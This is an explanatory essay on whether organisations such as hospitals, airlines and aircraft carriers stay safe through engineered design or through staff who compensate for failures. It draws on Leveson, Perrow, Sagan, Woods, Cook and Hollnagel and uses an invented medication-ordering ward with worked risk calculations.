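# Whether institutions are robust by design or because people adapt to their failures

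## What it means for an institution to be robust, and four explanations of a good record

Hospitals, airlines, courts and payment systems often run for years without a disaster, although their machines break down and their staff make mistakes. Researchers in engineering, psychology and sociology disagree about why. Many safety engineers credit the institution's design, which keeps dangerous situations from arising or doing damage. Researchers in resilience engineering, a field that studies how people and organisations adapt to surprise, credit the staff who fix problems as they arise. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described people who had come to accept warning signs as normal. An institution may also simply have been lucky.

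The answer matters most to someone who wants to change the institution. A hospital can perhaps manage with fewer nurses if its good record comes from its software, but not if it comes from the nurses. AI makes the question urgent because it changes both an institution's design and its staff. An AI system that drafts drug orders introduces new kinds of error, and it may also leave the hospital with fewer or less practised people to notice them.

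### Reliability, safety, robustness and resilience

Each of these institutions is a socio-technical system, meaning people, machines, rules and organisations that together do a job. The term is useful because problems often start in the connections between the parts. For example, a hospital laboratory can analyse every blood sample correctly, but a patient can still suffer if a result gets lost on its way to the doctor.

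Reliability is how consistently a part or a system does its specified job under stated conditions. An infusion pump that consistently delivers the exact rate on its dial is reliable, even if a nurse has set the wrong rate. Safety is a different property. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a matter of controlling dangerous states through design. In *Safety-III*, she defines it as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Her example is a gun that works equally well in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but is safe to fire only in the desert, pointed away from the shooter. Leveson adds that most major accidents happen while a system is running with high reliability. This is weaker support for the distinction than the gun example, because systems that have no accidents also ordinarily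 run with high reliability.

The hazard changes between the desert and the mall. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For example, a wrong dose on a drug chart is a hazard, but it hurts someone only if the drug is given to a patient whom that dose can harm.

Robustness is the ability to keep working under disturbances. Hospitals, for example, have backup generators to keep ventilators and monitors running during a power cut. Such protection has limits, and a generator with two days of fuel is no help on the third day. In *Resilience is a Verb*, the systems engineer David Woods (2018) argues that pursuing efficiency tends to sharpen this limit: average performance improves, but large collapses make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

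Resilience is the ability to adjust and keep going when something happens that the design did not foresee. After a mass-casualty accident, an emergency department may treat patients in corridors, borrow staff from other wards and postpone whatever can wait, although no plan laid out that particular arrangement. Many writers use the word more loosely, and Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted its technical uses into four:

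- rebound, the return to normal after a shock;
- robustness, under another name;
- graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, which lets a system stretch when a surprise pushes it past its usual limits;
- sustained adaptability, which comes from a structure that lets a network of units go on adapting as conditions change over the years.

The overcrowded emergency department shows graceful extensibility. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), reviewing the field's first twenty years in *Resilience Engineering*, explain that Woods thinks it misleading to call robustness resilience. He places the field's own contribution in the last two items on the list. The distinctions matter in practice because spending money on one quality can weaken another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which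 withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound.

### A ward with a clean record

An invented example helps distinguish the explanations of a good record. Doctors on a hospital ward order drugs on a screen, and the system sometimes produces a wrong dose because it fills in the default strength for a different form of the drug. Most of these doses are slightly off, but a few are ten times too high. Over five years, the ward's incident log shows hardly any dosing errors and no serious injuries from them.

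The ward is fictional, but the fault is familiar. Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 clinicians and computer-support staff at three Sydney hospitals that used the same commercial record system. They note that electronic systems reduce medication errors overall but also create errors that paper charts made unlikely or impossible, such as a doctor picking the wrong dose from a drop-down menu.

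Four different histories could lie behind the ward's log.

| Explanation | Does a wrong dose get past the software? | Does a patient receive it? | Why does the log stay clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No | No | The software blocks the order |
| Compensation | Yes | No | A nurse catches the dose and corrects it |
| Normalisation | Yes | Yes | Staff no longer count a small error as an error |
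| Luck | Yes | Yes | No patient vulnerable to that dose has yet received it |

On the design explanation, the software checks each order against a safe range and blocks anything outside it. The Sydney hospitals had made similar changes. Their system warned a doctor who ordered a second blood-thinning drug for a patient already on one, and it required anyone ordering hydromorphone, a strong opioid, to confirm the dose. A warning is only partly a design safeguard, because it fails when a busy doctor clicks it away. Staff also told Kinlay and colleagues that changes to the software could bring new types of error, so a design with a good record may not keep it after the next update.

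Compensation means that people correct or work around a failure before it does harm. In the invented ward, a nurse sees 50 milligrams on the screen, knows that the patient should have 5, and rings the doctor. The people Kinlay and colleagues interviewed said that front-line clinicians in Sydney also found most of the errors that were caught, pharmacists when they reviewed orders and nurses when they made their checks before giving a drug. One specialist who maintained the software described getting no alerts from it about these errors and relying on clinicians to report them.

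This kind of work is easy to overlook. If the nurse corrects the dose and moves on to the next bed, her manager sees a quiet shift and a computer that seems to be working. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, because staff fill the gaps, and that managers may then cut the resources staff need to do so.

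Kinlay and colleagues cite earlier research at two hospitals that found 493 errors of this kind, only 13% of which hospital staff had already detected. So clinicians can find most of the errors that a hospital knows about and still miss most of the errors that exist. These errors are hard to catch partly because a nurse has to work out what the doctor meant from what the screen shows, and a plausible wrong dose doesn't stand out the way a tenfold overdose of a common drug does. Because the pharmacist and the nurse both read the same order, the ward is also exposed to common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

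Normalisation takes two forms, which can occur on the same ward. Suppose the rules require a second nurse to check every high-risk drug. On a short-staffed night the nurses skip the check, and nothing bad happens. They skip it again the next week, then on most nights, and eventually a newcomer learns the job without it. In this process, called normalisation of deviance, people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Researchers call the second form drift, in which everyday practice moves slowly towards the limit of safe operation through steps that each look reasonable.

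Normalisation of outcomes happens when people come to accept a bad result as normal. A patient receives 12 milligrams instead of 10 and spends the afternoon drowsy. Staff have seen this often enough to regard it as part of a hospital stay, so nobody files a report, and the log stays clean although the ward has slightly harmed someone. Some small differences in dose really are harmless, and a ward that investigated all of them would have little time for patients. Whether staff are right to ignore a difference depends on how they know it is harmless. Leveson makes a similar point about doctors who prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses: a good result in one patient does not establish that the practice is safe, and only carefully controlled studies can give high assurance.

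A good record may also be due to luck. The ward may have sent out dangerous doses for five years and happened to give none of them to a patient with failing kidneys. As an invented example, suppose 40 badly wrong doses reach patients each year, and each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of going to someone frail enough to suffer serious harm. The chance that none of the 200 doses over five years goes to such a patient is (199/200)<sup>200</sup>, or about 37%. More than a third of wards this dangerous would therefore go five years without a serious injury, and their managers might well credit good software.

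Leveson gives a real case of the same kind, in which a nurse did not give a particular drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no patient had come to harm. But the hospital had introduced a new procedure that required the drug, nobody had told her, and everyone involved believed someone else was giving it. She omitted the drug as reliably as before, but doing so was now dangerous. Leveson also cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with a gradual change in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose. The absence of earlier losses had changed people's perception of the risk without changing the risk itself.

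### What the log can show

Real incident reports fit more than one of these explanations. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* (Cottell, Wätterbjörk and Hälleberg Nyman, 2020) examined 775 reports from Swedish hospitals. Wrong dose was the most common error, and most incidents did no harm. Errors in prescribing reached patients less often than errors in giving the drug. Compensation would explain this difference, since several people may see an order before the drug is given, but hardly anyone is placed to catch a mistake made while giving it. But a pharmacist's software might also have stopped some of those orders, and the doses that reached patients without harming them may have been harmless by chance.

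Hospital reporting systems also contain only a small fraction of the incidents that occur, according to de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012) in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*. Kinlay and colleagues put the share of errors that arise from the software at 1.2% to 34.8%, and they attribute part of the spread to how researchers looked for them. Incentives distort the count further. Leveson describes agencies that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. People reported fewer incidents, while serious accidents increased.

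Broadly defined, a near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* uses a narrower definition, which requires that something prevented the harm. A nurse who stops a tenfold overdose has produced a near miss under either definition. If the patient takes the overdose and happens to tolerate it, the event is a near miss only under the broad definition. A hospital whose reporting form puts both events in one category can't tell from its records whether harm was avoided through compensation or luck.

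More than one of the four explanations may apply to the same record. On the invented ward, the software might block every tenfold overdose of one drug and nurses might catch those of another, while small errors might pass as normal.

### Two opposite things called adaptation

People who say that institutions work because of "human adaptation" can mean two opposite things. Suppose a hospital's ordering system is faulty. One nurse sees an order for 50 milligrams, rings the doctor and gives 5, which makes the patient safer. Another sees 12 milligrams where 10 would be right and gives it without further thought, which lowers the standard without making the patient safer. Both nurses keep the ward moving, and if the first files no report, neither case appears in the log.

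Much of the dispute over institutions comes from treating these as the same. A writer thinking of the first nurse concludes that adaptation keeps hospitals safe, while one thinking of the second concludes that adaptation is how disasters begin. Both can be right, because they are describing different acts. Herrera and colleagues report a warning about this from within resilience engineering, where the safety researcher Sidney Dekker lists treating local adaptations as good for safety among the field's traps. In fishing, he says, the argument for flexibility has more to do with accepting danger than with reducing it.

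Compensation can also turn into the other kind of adaptation, in which people accept a broken system as normal. Suppose the nurses learn that the ordering system's default strength for a certain drug is always wrong, and correct it by hand without telling anyone. At first this protects every patient. After a year the correction is routine on the ward, but the people who maintain the software have never heard of the fault, and an agency nurse on her first night gives the wrong dose shown on the screen.

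A manager who cannot tell the nurse who rang the doctor from the colleagues who stopped doing the check can do damage by demanding stricter compliance or by praising flexibility. Woods describes organisations that treat each surprise as a failure to follow the rules and respond with stricter compliance. On the ward, this might restore the second nurse's check, but it might also teach the nurse who questions an order that it is safer for her to give what the screen shows. A manager who praises flexibility in general is no better able to distinguish her from her colleagues.

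## Robustness that comes from design

A safety engineer trying to improve the ward would start with the ordering screen rather than the nurses. If the software cannot send an order for a tenfold overdose, it matters less whether the nurse on duty is experienced, tired or new. Leveson argues for this approach in *Safety-III* and, at greater length, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Her argument moves from what safety is, to why accidents happen, to which ways of preventing them should take priority.

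### Why reliable parts are not enough

Leveson calls safety an emergent property. It depends on how the parts of a system interact, so nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one at a time. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a valve in a nuclear power plant. An engineer can measure how reliably the valve opens and closes, but cannot say whether it is safe without knowing what the rest of the plant is doing.

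Accidents in which nothing breaks are the best evidence for this claim. Leveson and colleagues explain that NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander even though every part worked as specified. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal. The software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of landing, so the software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

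The decisions of different people can combine in the same way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who normally made sure they were closed had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividing walls, which made loading easy but let the water run to one side as the ship turned. Designers, schedulers and crew had each made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but none of them saw the combined effect. A few years earlier, a sister ship had sailed to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived safely.

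If safety depends on interactions, making each part more reliable will not guarantee it. Engineers have traditionally pictured an accident as a chain of events and tried to break one of the links. Suppose moisture could corrode a pressurised tank until it burst. Engineers can coat the metal, make it thicker or put up a screen to catch the fragments, and Leveson accepts that such measures work well for simple physical failures. But the chain leaves out less direct causes. For example, a manager who was short of money might have dropped a plan to lower the pressure as the tank aged.

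Leveson describes accidents as failures to control hazards. An investigator who follows her method names the dangerous state and asks why the existing controls did not prevent it. When a nurse did not give a drug before a new kind of surgery, investigators using this method found that the routine handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, that the electronic record did not specify who should give it, and that no procedure required anyone to check. An account based on the chain of events would have started with the nurse's omission and made it look like the cause. Three such events occurred before anyone investigated in this way.

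Leveson therefore says engineers should eliminate a hazard if they can, otherwise make it less likely, and as a last resort limit the harm it does. For example, a hospital patient may have separate tubes for drugs, oxygen and liquid food, and staff can connect the wrong ones. A manufacturer can eliminate this hazard by giving each kind of tube a connector that does not fit the others. A hospital that keeps universal connectors can reduce misconnections through rules and working practices, but some will probably still happen. It can also give staff a way to notice a wrong connection and reverse it before it does serious harm. Leveson thinks the safest solution is usually to combine prevention with a means of reversal. Universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, but she argues, without giving figures, that the injuries they allow may cost more in the long run.

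On the invented ward, removing the faulty default would be the equivalent of a special connector, since the doctor would have to enter a strength for the form of the drug she has chosen. Checking the dose against a safe range would come second, and watching the patient closely with an antidote at hand would come third. The comparison with tubing is imperfect. Nobody needs to connect a feeding tube to an oxygen supply, so a manufacturer can make that connection impossible without harming any patient. But a very high dose is occasionally the right treatment, so software that makes it impossible will sometimes do harm. Leveson recognises that doctors often have to choose between dangerous options, and she recommends giving them as much information and help as possible in those cases.

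### How a control structure works on the ward

Leveson's theory of accidents is called STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller, which may be a person or a machine, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to maintain a process model, or picture of the current state of things, and chooses its next action based on that model.

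On the ward, the process is the delivery of drugs to a patient, and the hazard is a dose that is unsafe for that patient. The ordering software is one controller. It can accept an order, block it or warn the doctor, and its feedback is whatever the record holds about the patient's weight, kidneys and other drugs. If the patient's kidneys begin to fail overnight and the laboratory result has not reached the record by morning, the software's process model still shows healthy kidneys. The software therefore accepts a dose that has become dangerous, even though no component has broken.

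The nurse is a second controller of the same process. She can give the dose, withhold it or ring the doctor, and she has feedback the software lacks, because she can see that the patient is confused and has barely urinated. This protects the patient only if she realises the software has not taken these signs into account. If she assumes the software checks doses against kidney function, and its developers assumed nurses would, nobody checks. Leveson and colleagues cite the psychologist Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers share a process in this way.

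Other loops connect the bedside to the rest of the hospital. The ward manager controls staffing and procedures, and much of her feedback comes from the incident log, which leaves out any wrong dose that a nurse corrects without reporting it. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a health minister who receives no reports of problems with a town's water and so thinks it is cleaner than it is. The software company and the regulator each act on their own feedback, which can be wrong in the same way.

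Two aircraft accidents show what happens when the process model is wrong. Many airliners slow down after landing with thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Because reversers are dangerous in flight, software can keep them from opening until the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, describes an Airbus A320 that skimmed over water on the runway when it landed at Warsaw. For this and other reasons, the software registered the aircraft as still in the air and did not open the reversers when the pilots commanded it to. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so gently in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The pilots thought the reversers were opening as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. With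 the reversers still closed, this drove the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

### What counts as design

Leveson uses the word design to cover equipment and also controls such as maintenance and operating procedures, government regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and people's own incentives. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a crash that shows why these other controls matter. In April 1994, a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people. One factor was the software in the flight control computers. Earlier incidents had exposed the problem, and a service bulletin described a modification to fix it. But nobody had labelled the computers a cause of those incidents, so the bulletin only recommended the change, and the airline decided to wait until the computers next needed repair. Engineers had a fix before the crash, but the other controls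 failed to ensure that it was installed in time.

Incentives can also undermine a control that looks sound. Some hospitals have moved complex operations to outpatient units, where care is cheaper, and have added minimum staffing levels, pauses before each procedure and checklists to protect patients. Leveson reports that doctors and nurses often waive these controls because they add cost and delay to a service meant mainly to save money. She regards this as a design problem, which hospitals should solve by reducing the conflict between safety and speed rather than by telling staff to try harder.

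Such a broad definition makes the view hard to test. If culture, incentives and training all count as design, someone can credit any good record to good design and blame any accident on bad design. Design remains distinct from compensation if it covers only what an institution arranges in advance, such as a rule that a second nurse must check every opioid dose. A nurse who rings the doctor because 50 milligrams looks wrong is compensating, but she can do so only because she has a phone, a few minutes to spare and enough standing to question a doctor, all of which the hospital can arrange.

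### What a second and third check are worth

One familiar way to make a system robust is redundancy, or having more than one part or person able to do the same job. Suppose a pharmacist and two nurses each check every order, and each misses 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects all the checkers, such as a screen on which the wrong dose looks normal. This is a common-cause failure, and it lets 1 error in 1,000 past everybody. The remaining misses are still independent and add (9/1,000)<sup>3</sup>, which is less than 1 in a million. In total, about 1 error in 1,000 reaches a patient, a thousand times as many as before.

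| Number of checks | Errors that get through if all misses are independent | Errors that get through if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With a shared cause, the second check is well worth having, but the third achieves almost nothing, so the hospital would do better to change the screen. In a hospital with 10,000 wrong orders a year, three independent checks would let one through in a century, while three checks with a shared cause would let through about ten a year. Assuming that each checker misses only 1 error in 100 is also generous, since staff at the two hospitals that Kinlay and colleagues cited missed most of the errors that arose from the software.

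The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the rubber seal, or O-ring, whose failure destroyed it, but the first seal's failure caused the backup to fail too. Leveson and colleagues add that the backup made the people who approved the launch too confident that the shuttle would survive cold weather. The researchers rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety. It can protect against random failures of parts, but not against mistakes in the design of the whole system.

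### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about safeguards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he first thought about industrial accidents when a US government commission asked him to help investigate the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that adding more warnings and safeguards fails because it makes a system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for instance, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

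*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's later summary of his theory, describes four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any of them separately, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency flow of water into the reactor, which made the situation worse. The designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could mislead the operators. Over half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was happening.

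Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot readily understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, but an assembly line is not, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. The second is tight coupling, which means steps follow in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

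A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. *Normal Accidents*, a review on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, puts hospitals in the same category.

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because their possibility is an inescapable part of the system, not because they happen often. Trying harder cannot remove it, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, since events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. If it is also complex, it needs local control too, since only operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow therefore recommends abandoning the systems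 that could cause the worst catastrophes, scaling them back sharply, or rebuilding them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas on the organisations that controlled US nuclear weapons, which had every reason to be careful. He examined their accidents and near misses using Perrow's theory and a more optimistic one, high reliability theory, which emphasises training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. Perrow reports that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military did worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone should have expected. He attributes the problems to the inherent limits of organisational safety rather than to incompetence.

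Sagan also argued that redundancy may do more harm than good. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error (also called common-cause failure), which could happen if an extra guard were working for the attackers. The second is social shirking, in which guards relax because they know others are on duty. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks.

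The ward's figures show how shirking could make an extra check harmful. Two careful checkers let through about 1 error in 925 if a tenth of their misses share a cause. If adding a third makes all of them twice as likely to miss an error, and the share of misses with a common cause stays the same, about 1 in 500 gets through. Whether people relax that much is an empirical question. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the dangers but points out that they show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

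### The system-safety reply

Leveson and colleagues agree that more complex systems are likely to have more accidents, because engineers cannot fully plan or test their interactions and operators find the systems harder to manage in a crisis. But they deny that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. Perrow's chart places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners rarely crash. He placed most manufacturing and mining in less dangerous parts of the chart, although mines, oil refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents.

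They argue that part of the problem is that Perrow classified industries rather than designs. Air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes in time. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his chart circular.

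Leveson and colleagues also argue that a system can become safer without becoming more complex. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one or separate two processes that affect each other. A connector that fits only one kind of tube, for example, does not add an alarm, a second checker or anything for staff to monitor.

Perrow makes concessions that bring the two sides closer. He accepts that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser, and that separation rules did this to some extent for air traffic. He also says that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. His theory therefore explains fewer disasters than its fame might suggest. Efficiency accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Perrow describes Canadian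 reactors as reportedly safer than American ones but far less efficient, and Leveson and colleagues agree that simple, loosely coupled designs are often inefficient.

The accident records are weaker evidence against Perrow than they seem. He expects catastrophes to be rare, because many conditions have to coincide. After gas from a chemical plant killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India, the US government counted 17 domestic releases over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions for a catastrophe were missing each time. Leveson and colleagues concede that Sagan's near misses could mean either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well. Sixty years without an accidental nuclear explosion could also be due to either, and the ward's clean log is similarly ambiguous.

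Leveson's positive evidence has a similar weakness. She says that industries with low accident rates use system safety engineering. Yet she and her colleagues criticise high reliability researchers for picking organisations with good records and assuming that their practices explain those records. Aviation analyses its hazards carefully, but it also has highly trained pilots, and its record alone cannot show how much each contributes to safety.

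The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a more specific test because it covers only keeping submarines watertight and helping them recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues report that in 45 years the navy had no loss that involved a lack of hull integrity, though it had other kinds of losses. They warn that the programme may not transfer easily. Flooding is always disastrous for a submarine's mission, so safety rarely conflicts with the navy's other goals, and the navy has no competitors to put it out of business.

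### Can engineers foresee enough?

The reply leaves open whether engineers can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough to design for it. The best argument on Leveson's side is that they don't need to predict every sequence of events. Many different slips could lead someone to join a feeding tube to an oxygen supply, but connectors that don't fit together prevent the connection whatever the slip, even if nobody has thought of it. Engineers need a list of dangerous states, which is much shorter than a list of the ways to reach them.

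This argument is most convincing when a state is always dangerous. But thrust reversers should stay closed in the air and open on the ground, so a safeguard on them works only if the software's process model correctly represents whether the plane has landed. At Warsaw, a safeguard against one hazard created another on a wet runway. Perrow predicts that added safeguards will cause accidents of this kind, although the example is Leveson's.

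She could answer that a better analysis would have included the wet runway. She similarly says that modern methods can detect flaws like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the tsunami flooded a basement that contained essential electrical equipment. That is plausible for Fukushima, since a flooded basement is easy to imagine, but it is always easier to see after an accident which interaction mattered. In a fair test, engineers would list the dangerous interactions in a new system before it went into service, and then compare their list with what went wrong.

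Leveson admits that designing for unforeseen events may not always be possible. When one happens, she relies on people to deal with it, provided that the design lets them tell that something is wrong, gives them accurate information in time and leaves them some means of acting on it. The operators at Fukushima were highly trained, but without electricity they had neither the information nor the means to act. By her account, even a well-designed ward needs a nurse who notices that 50 milligrams is wrong and has time to ring the doctor.

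## People who correct failures before they do harm

Leveson would keep people in a system to deal with whatever its designers did not foresee. Researchers in resilience engineering agree, but they think people do this on every shift rather than in rare emergencies. They argue that every design is incomplete, that every working institution has faults, and that staff make up for these problems so routinely that hardly anyone notices. If they are right, a manager who thinks of the ward's nurse as a backup for the ordering software underestimates how much she already does to keep patients safe.

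### Systems that run with faults in them

The physician Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a treatise of 18 short points from around 2000, starts from the premise that dangerous industries have built up layers of defence, such as backup equipment, training, certification and work rules. One failure rarely gets through all of them, so a catastrophe needs several small failures to coincide.

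But this also leaves small failures in place. People treat them as minor because none does serious damage alone, and it is hard to predict which will do serious damage in combination. Removing them all would cost too much, and every new machine or reorganisation changes which ones are present. Cook concludes that complex systems always run in a degraded state. They keep working because designed safeguards stop most failures early and practitioners stop most of the rest.

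He writes that practitioners do this by moving vulnerable parts of the system out of danger, concentrating staff and equipment where they expect demand, preparing a way to retreat, and watching for early signs of trouble. On the invented ward, a senior nurse who expects a difficult night might move the frailest patient nearer the desk and assign the most complicated infusion to her most experienced colleague.

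Cook also warns that a good record can encourage risky changes. When accidents are rare, managers may bring in new technology to remove frequent small failures, and in doing so create rare large ones. For example, an electronic ordering system eliminates illegible handwriting, but it can send the same wrong default to every ward.

Cook and Leveson agree that safety is an emergent property and that accidents have no single root cause. They differ over how many faults engineers can find and remove beforehand. Cook reports no data of his own, and parts of his treatise are hard to test. He says, for example, that catastrophe is always just around the corner, and no accident-free period at a hospital, however long, could disprove that. His claim that people make up for the remaining faults is easier to check, because researchers can watch them work.

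People who run large websites recognised their own work in Cook's account. The web engineer John Allspaw, in Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), called it required reading for his industry, although he was not sure Cook had ever thought of applying it there. In 2017 engineers from several companies met researchers from Ohio State University to compare software failures. Their STELLA report examines three cases in which components interacted in ways nobody had anticipated. Each weakness had been present for weeks or months before a minor event exposed it. The participants called such hidden weaknesses "dark debt". The engineers making the repairs each understood only part of the software, so they had to work out how it behaved while fixing it.

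These cases fit Cook's description of hidden faults. But Cook, Woods and Allspaw all took part in the workshop, so it was not an independent test. The group also chose failures that had already attracted attention, and three such cases cannot show how often engineers correct a fault before anyone else notices.

### Work as people imagine it and work as people do it

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel explains why managers may not know about these corrections. He distinguishes work-as-imagined, what designers, managers and writers of procedures think happens, from work-as-done, what staff do. A hospital's procedure might require a nurse to check each drug at the bedside without interruption. But a relative asks her a question, the scanner needs charging and a patient has gone for an X-ray. She finishes the drug round by reordering her tasks, borrowing a scanner and coming back later.

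On this view, staff who depart from a procedure aren't necessarily guilty of misconduct. Nobody can write a procedure that covers every combination of patients, equipment and interruptions, and a nurse who stopped whenever the procedure didn't fit would leave patients without their drugs. But departures can also include the skipped checks that precede a disaster, so a manager who finds one can't tell from that alone whether to change the procedure or the practice.

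Hollnagel's *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) uses the distinction to propose what safety staff should study. Under Safety-I, which he considers the prevailing approach, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Managers respond to accidents, treat people mainly as a hazard and try to stop their performance from varying. Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. Managers treat people as a source of flexibility and try to understand how work usually succeeds before asking why it failed.

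He reasons that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments. A ward doctor who accepts the software's default drug strength saves time on every order, and the default is nearly always right. When it is wrong, she is doing the same thing she does every day. An investigator who examines only the bad order will see carelessness, and would need to watch many good orders to recognise a habit that her workload makes almost unavoidable.

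### When the capacity to adapt runs out

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility deals with a problem that Hollnagel's emphasis on success could obscure, which is that flexible staff can't always cope. Every person, team and organisation has a limited capacity to adapt, and Woods calls them saturated when demand has used it up. Because surprises keep coming, they will all approach saturation eventually. A unit that extends gracefully finds more capacity as it gets close, often with help from neighbouring units, so its resilience depends partly on whether they have capacity to spare.

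A hypothetical example shows why a manager can be surprised when nurses face more errors than they have time to correct. Suppose wrong orders reach the ward at random, averaging three per shift, and the nurses recognise all of them but have time to correct at most six per shift.

| Average wrong orders per shift | Orders the nurses have time to correct | Shifts with more than they can correct | Wrong doses that get through |
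|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | about 3% | about 1 every 20 shifts |
| 6 | 6 | about 39% | about 1 every shift |
| 3 | 3 | about 35% | about 2 every 3 shifts |

Doubling the number of wrong orders lets about 19 times as many through. In the first row, the nurses use about half the time available for corrections, so someone looking for savings might cut the available time to the average amount used. This would let about 13 times as many wrong doses through, although the software would be no worse.

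Woods and his colleagues describe a related pattern called decompensation. Staff compensate for a growing problem so well that results stay steady, until they can no longer keep up and the results collapse. A manager who tracks only injuries will get little warning of the collapse. She would learn more from how often nurses skip breaks, stay late or borrow staff from another ward.

### Aircraft carriers

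The best-known fieldwork on people who keep a dangerous operation safe took place on US Navy aircraft carriers. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two carriers under four captains through training and across the Pacific, and one of the researchers also observed a third carrier's first sea trials. They wanted to explain how a young crew, almost completely replaced every forty months, could launch and land aircraft at short intervals among fuel and live bombs.

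The researchers found that the rules in the manuals recorded past errors and listed what to avoid, but didn't explain how to make the whole ship work smoothly. Nobody knew every task. One carrier tried to install a computer system that would have required nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which the researchers judged almost impossible to provide. Crews learned by working beside experienced petty officers who moved between similar ships, and almost everyone was teaching one job while learning another.

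The ship had a steep hierarchy, but flight operations did not follow it closely. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights immediately if he saw danger. Superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

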